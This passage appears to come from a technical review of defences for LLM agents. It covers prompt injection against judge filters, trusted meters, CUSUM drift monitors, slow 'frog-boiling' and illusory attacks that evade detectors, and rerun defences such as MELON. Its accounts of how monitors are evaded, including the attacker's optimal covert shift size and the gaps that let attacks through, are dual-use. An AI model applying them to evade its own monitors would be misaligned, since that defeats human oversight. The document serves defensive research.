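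Verifying the margin is harder, because each insertion that a developer tries gives only a lower limit on η̄, while the corollary requires an upper limit over every permitted change and every threshold. Ray proves that if an attacker can give violations the same range of scores as compliant actions, a filter that uses only the score must block every compliant action to avoid missing any violation.

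### Whether judges use the source of an instruction

A judge would be harder to mislead if it gave less authority to text from a tool. Ray tests whether judges do this with 123 pairs of identical actions, where the instruction comes from the user in one version and from a tool in the other. Ray's rule is that only the user can authorise an action, so a judge should give the tool version a higher risk score.

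Of the 123 pairs, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorised version higher in 116, equal in 6, and lower in 1. The 3-billion-parameter judge ranked 15 pairs correctly and gave equal scores in the other 108. A half-billion-parameter judge gave equal scores in all 123. The smaller judges were given the source information but mostly did not use it.

The 7-billion-parameter judge's result is encouraging, but the test measured rankings within pairs, and a filter has to apply one threshold to all actions. An authorised payment might still score higher than an unauthorised email. The labels in this test were also always correct, and Ray did not add text written to disguise its source. A model of the same family and size missed 26 of the 35 violations after the 16-token insertion, up from 9 before it, although those instructions carried no labels of origin.

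### Separating the filter's inputs from the agent's

A designer can protect the filter by giving it information that outsiders cannot write. For costs, that information comes from a trusted meter, such as the ledger behind the payments assistant's daily cap. Ray notes that the insertions do not affect the rules on spending caps and revoked access, because a filter can enforce those without a judge.

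With a trusted meter, Q-Barrier could enforce a hard limit without relying on its critics. The filter would block any action whose highest possible immediate cost exceeds the remaining budget. If 4 units remain and no action can cost more than 1, for example, the agent can take at least four more actions. The total cost could never exceed the budget, whatever the agent's history contains. This guarantee requires a fallback action that costs nothing, which a robot already sliding towards a hazard may not have. It also covers only what a trusted system can measure, which includes euros spent but not whether an email has revealed something private.

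Without a trusted meter, the filter can assume that every step has the highest possible cost. In the earlier example, it would correctly compute 10 − 12 = −2 without using the reports. However, if honest steps cost 0.5 on average, the agent would have to stop after 10 steps when its budget should have lasted for 20.

The corresponding remedy for judges is to withhold untrusted text. A judge that reads only the user's request and the proposed action gives outsiders fewer places to insert text, though the action may still contain text the agent copied from a web page. Ray describes CaMeL, a design by other researchers that separates control from data, as an attempt to reduce the robustness margin through the system's architecture.

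Withholding the text makes the judge less accurate, because some violations are recognisable only from that text. Suppose these make up 30% of violations, and the judge blocks 10% of them, the same rate at which it blocks compliant actions. If it misses 2% of the other violations, it misses 28% overall. A judge that reads everything might miss 2% of ordinary violations and 60% of those that come with an insertion. Withholding the text would then miss fewer violations only if more than about 45% of them came with an insertion. That could well be the case for an assistant that rarely breaks the rules unless somebody steers it.

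Labeling each entry with its source lets the judge keep the text. The surrounding software has to attach the labels, because an outsider could write a false one into the text itself. A fixed rule can then act on the labels, as Tether does when it refuses administrator rights to an agent that has read anything untrusted. Such a rule works even if a judge would overlook the source, but it also blocks legitimate actions based on untrusted material. Labels also identify an entry's source without showing whether the entry is accurate. For example, a false invoice that a user pastes in may carry the user's label.

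A filter can also give less weight to records that nobody has checked. Suppose ten trusted records give an action an average cost of 1.0, and an outsider adds forty with an average of 0.2. The plain average is 0.36. If each unchecked record counts for a tenth as much as a trusted one, the average is 0.77. But the outsider can bring it back down to 0.36 by adding 400 records instead of forty. Limiting the unchecked records to 20% of the total weight keeps the average at or above 0.84, however many the outsider adds. However, if the unchecked records are honest and the cost really has fallen to 0.2, the estimate will stay far too high until somebody checks them.

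Developers could also train the cost critics on falsified histories, much as Sasnauskas and colleagues trained a bandit learner against false rewards. The true costs are available in a simulator, so the critics could learn to predict them from the falsified histories. This approach would probably have the same limits as the bandit training, including its dependence on a recognisable pattern in the false signals.

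Another option is to let unchecked history make the filter stricter but never more permissive. For example, an odd email could make the payments filter ask the user for approval, but no email could remove an existing approval requirement. The train's shield could likewise use unverified readings to increase the stopping distance, but reduce it only using instruments that outsiders cannot reach. Under this rule, a false history cannot make the filter allow an action that the trusted information alone would forbid. An outsider could still cause needless blocks, and the filter would lose most of the benefit of adapting, since it could no longer learn from ordinary experience that a restriction is unnecessary.

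## Detecting that the policy itself has shifted

Steering can change an agent's behaviour well before the agent breaks a rule. Suppose 5% of the payments assistant's steps are normally invoice payments made without asking its user. The filter allows these payments and would still allow them if the share rose to 15%, but a monitor that tracks the share could detect the rise. How long detection takes depends mainly on the size of the rise.

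### The cumulative-sum test

The standard tool is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It compares the old behaviour, p₀, with a suspected new behaviour, p₁. After each step, the monitor updates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)]),

where x_t is what the agent did at step t. It raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. The maximum with zero prevents a long quiet period from building up credit that would delay a later alarm.

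To look for a rise from 5% to 15%, the monitor adds ln(0.15/0.05), or 1.099, whenever the assistant pays without asking. On all other steps it subtracts 0.111, because ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.111. At the old rate, the sum falls by about 0.05 per step on average and stays near zero.

The threshold h controls how often false alarms occur. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of e^h on the average number of steps before a false alarm. With h = ln 1000, or about 6.9, the average is at least 1,000 steps. If the assistant's runs last 100 steps, one run in ten could still have a false alarm.

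After the rate has risen to 15%, the sum gains an average of

0.15 × 1.099 − 0.85 × 0.111 ≈ 0.070

per step. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new behaviour and the old, a measure of how much evidence one step provides for the change. The sum has to climb to 6.9 at 0.070 per step, so detection takes about 6.9/0.070, or 98 steps. The table gives the same calculation for smaller rises, each with a test tuned to that rise.

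| New rate | KL divergence per step | Steps to detect | Extra payments without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.0702 | 98 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 330 | 17 |
| 7% | 0.0038 | 1,800 | 37 |
| 6% | 0.0010 | 7,000 | 70 |

For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, so halving the rise roughly quadruples the delay and roughly doubles the number of extra payments before the alarm. A rise to 7% would take about 18 runs of 100 steps to detect, so the monitor has to carry its sum from one run to the next.

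Tuning also affects which rises the test reliably detects. When it is tuned to detect a rise to 15%, the sum still falls on average at any rate below about 9.2%, so at 7% only a chance cluster of payments would set off an alarm. Developers can run several tests side by side, each tuned to a different rise, but every added test is another source of false alarms.

A more sophisticated test on the same data would not help much. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) restates the classical result that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given limit on false alarms. This result assumes independent observations and known distributions before and after the change.

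Practical detectors can be much slower than the theoretical limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studied how soon a monitor can detect that a language model has started hallucinating. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. A learned detector took 11 to 13 tokens when it caught the change, but every detector tested missed more than two-thirds of the changes. Itkin attributes most of the extra delay to the detector's score, which captured only about 22% of the available divergence. The theoretical minimum is uncertain because it relies on a Gaussian model that fit the data poorly.

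### An attacker who moves slowly

An attacker who knows the false-alarm limit can choose a shift that is hard to detect. Let γ be the required average number of steps between false alarms. For a fixed shift, the detection delay grows in proportion to ln γ, so raising γ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles it. But Ramtin and colleagues proved that if the attacker makes the shift smaller as γ increases, the delay can grow in proportion to γ, so that detecting the attack takes about as long as waiting for a false alarm.

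A smaller shift takes longer to detect but does less harm per step, so the attacker has to balance the two. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) finds that total damage is greatest when the shift is proportional to 1/√γ, where γ is the average time to a false alarm. If a developer made false alarms a hundred times rarer, the attacker's best shift would be a tenth as large but could go undetected for a hundred times as long. If damage per step is proportional to the size of the shift, total damage would be about ten times greater.

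These attackers make one small change and keep it. Another attacker could keep increasing the rate gradually, and detection would then depend on the monitor's baseline. Suppose the rate of payments made without asking rises steadily from 5% to 15% over 10,000 steps. With a fixed baseline of 5%, the test for 15% would typically raise an alarm by about step 5,300, when the rate is just over 10%.

If the monitor re-estimates its baseline from the last 1,000 steps, that baseline stays only half a percentage point behind the current rate. Even at the start, a test tuned to a half-point rise would need about 27,000 steps to detect it, but the attacker triples the rate in 10,000.

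Security researchers have known about this problem for some time. *A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (2023) describes "frog-boiling" attacks, in which an adversary disrupts a network without ever exceeding the detector's rejection threshold. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studies a related attack on detectors that keep retraining on new data. The attacker supplies training inputs that make a later attack look normal, without causing false alarms on honest data.

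### A learner that is supposed to change

A developer could keep the baseline fixed for a conventional policy, but an in-context learner is meant to change its behaviour, so a fixed baseline will raise alarms when that happens. For example, an assistant should ask less often if the user keeps approving small invoices. Genuine approvals that raise the rate from 5% to 15% trigger the alarm after about 98 steps, just as doctored approvals do.

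A shift by itself is therefore not evidence of steering. If 19 out of 20 shifts of this size come from legitimate learning, about 19 out of 20 alarms will have a benign cause. Raising the threshold provides stronger evidence that the behaviour has changed, but doesn't help identify the cause.

To distinguish steering from learning, a monitor needs information about where the evidence in the assistant's history came from. The direction of the change is also not enough, because a steered assistant follows the evidence in its history too, and some of that evidence is false.

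The agent may have no stable old behaviour to compare with, because p₀ changes as it learns. The transition tables in ProbGuard and SafetyDrift don't solve this, since they average over old histories. If a monitor raises no alarm, that is only weak reassurance, because steady evidence can change behaviour abruptly.

### Monitors for agents that go off course

Some recent monitors look for signs that a run is going wrong instead of comparing the agent with its past behaviour. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to decide whether an agent's trajectory contains an anomaly and identify the first bad step. The agent can then return to the state before that step and try again.

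TrajAD created its training examples by taking successful runs from 13 kinds of task, inserting an error at a chosen step, and having a language model continue from there. The errors made the agent fail, waste steps, or carry on when it should have stopped. The dataset has 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal. On held-out runs, TrajAD had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%, compared with 79.1% and 69.0% for the same model without the training. It correctly identified and described the bad step in 53.8% of cases, while the untrained models did so in less than 10%. It also transferred fairly well to a type of task left out of training, though it was less accurate at locating the error.

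If these figures describe the anomalous class, TrajAD flagged about 17% of normal runs. At a rate of one anomaly per hundred runs, only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. More importantly for steering, all of its anomalies are artificial mistakes, and TrajAD reports no test against an adversary. A steered assistant that pays the attacker's invoice efficiently and then stops might look normal.

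*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a monitor that uses fixed rules to detect problems. ("Steering" in the title means helpful correction.) LivePlan represents a run as a graph of actions and a sequence of phases, such as finding a bug, patching it and validating the patch. Ten signals show that the agent has skipped a phase, entered a loop, repeated an action or stayed in one phase for too long. LivePlan blocks an action that skips a phase or continues a loop, up to five times in a row. It allows other flagged actions but gives the agent advice, which is either a stock message or a suggestion from a stronger language model.

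LivePlan raised an agent's success rate on a set of difficult programming tasks from 21.8% to 34.1% with DeepSeek-V3, from 13.2% to 28.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 52.5% to 58.0% with MiniMax-M2.5. It cost an average of $0.08 more per task. Much of the gain came from the stronger model's advice, since the same rules with only stock messages raised success rates by 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points.

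The signals are useful for helping an agent but would be poor evidence of steering, because they appeared in 86% of ordinary runs on the difficult tasks and 78% on an easier set. LivePlan reports no test against an adversary. An agent steered into making a harmful edit while following the usual phases might trigger none of the ten signals.

### Manipulations that leave no statistical trace

No monitor can detect steering from observations that are statistically identical with and without it. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows how an attacker can achieve this by rewriting what an agent observes. The paper calls an attack perfectly illusory if the agent's trajectories of observations and actions have exactly the same distribution as without an attack. A detector can then do no better than random guessing, however long it runs.

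Their simplest example has two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the right action depends on the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0, but also swaps the frequencies of the two reports, which a monitor can detect. The illusory attacker always lies about the first state and lies half of the time about the second. The agent still sees the first state in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of cases, so the attack is undetectable, but it does less damage, reducing the expected reward to 1/6 instead of 0.

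In longer tasks, the attacker shows the agent a simulated world that starts in a different state and responds realistically to the agent's actions. In CartPole, the agent balances an imaginary pole while the real one falls. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested such attacks on four simulated control tasks, using a CUSUM detector set to flag 3% of honest episodes. They also trained attackers to keep the attacked and honest distributions close enough to escape the detector, though not identical. The table gives the share of episodes that the detector flagged.

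| Task | Conventional attack | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| CartPole | 100% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 0% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Hopper | 95.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 2.8% |

The perfect attack still reduced the average reward in CartPole from 500 to 30, though in Hopper only from 958 to 679. Ten people watched short videos of the two simpler tasks. They marked 34% of honest episodes as suspicious, 32% of those under the trained illusory attack, and 81% of those under a conventional attack. A better detector might catch the trained attacks, but no detector that uses only the agent's observations and actions could catch the perfect ones.

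The conditions are demanding because the attacker must control all of the agent's observations and know how the environment responds to actions. The perfect attacks in these tests also relied on starting states symmetric around a point, which let the attacker show the agent a mirror image. The agent had no separate reward signal that could reveal the deception.

Someone who controls one supplier's emails cannot do this to the payments assistant, because the assistant also reads bank records and messages from its user. A monitor with a trusted view of the real state could compare that view with what the agent sees. Franzmeyer and colleagues also recommend protecting the observation channels themselves. Their agents had frozen conventional policies, but the limit applies to in-context learners too, because it depends on the data rather than how the agent uses it.

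### Rerunning the agent without part of its history

If a monitor knows which entries in the history are untrusted, it can test whether they influenced the agent's action. It records the action the agent proposes with the full history, then removes the untrusted entries and runs the agent again from the same state. If the action changes, the removed entries influenced it. This is Run and Ding's test of dependence on context, applied to two histories that differ only in the untrusted entries.

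In the earlier invoice example, the probability that the assistant pays without asking might be 0.60 given the full history and 0.02 given only the trusted part. Comparing one action from each run would be unreliable, because the assistant chooses partly at random. Even if the probability were 0.30 in both runs, two independent choices would differ 42% of the time. The monitor should compare action probabilities where it can, or repeat each run several times.

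It should also remove all the untrusted entries together. If each entry adds 0.1 nats of evidence, a hundred of them could have caused the whole change, but removing one at even odds only lowers the probability from 50% to about 47.5%. Finding the responsible entries would take many more runs.

Comparing the assistant's actions with and without part of its context works poorly when the task depends on the removed part. If the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice in an email, the assistant can't know the amount or the recipient without that email. The two actions will differ even if the invoice is genuine, so the monitor would raise an alarm on almost every task of this kind. Keeping the invoice while removing old feedback and stored memories would help, but somebody has to decide which entries the task needs, and the invoice itself may be false.

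*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by reversing the comparison. It runs the agent a second time with the same tool outputs, but masks the user's request by replacing it with a neutral task, such as summarising the material. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from an instruction in the retrieved material, because the masked run doesn't include the user's request. When it finds such a match, MELON stops the agent before it makes the call. It also stores calls from earlier masked runs, since the agent may follow a planted instruction sooner when it doesn't have the user's task to do.

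On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of prompt injection from 16.1% to 0.24%. It roughly doubled the number of model calls, although the two runs can happen in parallel. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 80.4% to 68.0%. MELON raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 harmless tasks, and in all nine the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues regard these tasks as real security risks. Still, tasks that depend on untrusted material remain difficult even when the comparison is reversed.

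The attacks came from earlier work, so these results do not show how well MELON resists an attacker who plans around it. Of the 66 attacks that evaded it across three models, 73% succeeded through the agent's written reply, which MELON does not check. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the error rate falls exponentially as MELON takes a vote across more neutral tasks for each action. With 100 tasks and their example values, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. But this requires errors to be independent, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same material every time. Voting across 100 tasks would also add 100 model calls per step.

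MELON would probably miss steering that works through experience. When the assistant sees only doctored ratings and a request for a summary, it has no reason to make a payment, so the two runs won't match. Another run with the user's request but without the ratings could reveal the ratings' influence. Zhu and colleagues did not test this kind of steering.

Rerunning the agent without its untrusted entries could also supply the moving baseline that CUSUM lacks. That baseline changes as the agent learns from trusted evidence, but an outsider who can write only untrusted entries cannot move it. A monitor could add up the differences between the two runs over many steps and detect an influence too small to see in one action. It would still raise alarms when the agent learned something true from an unchecked source, so a person might have to check that source. Rerunning every step would double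 the model calls, but if only 5% of steps involve payments, rerunning only those steps once would add about 5%.
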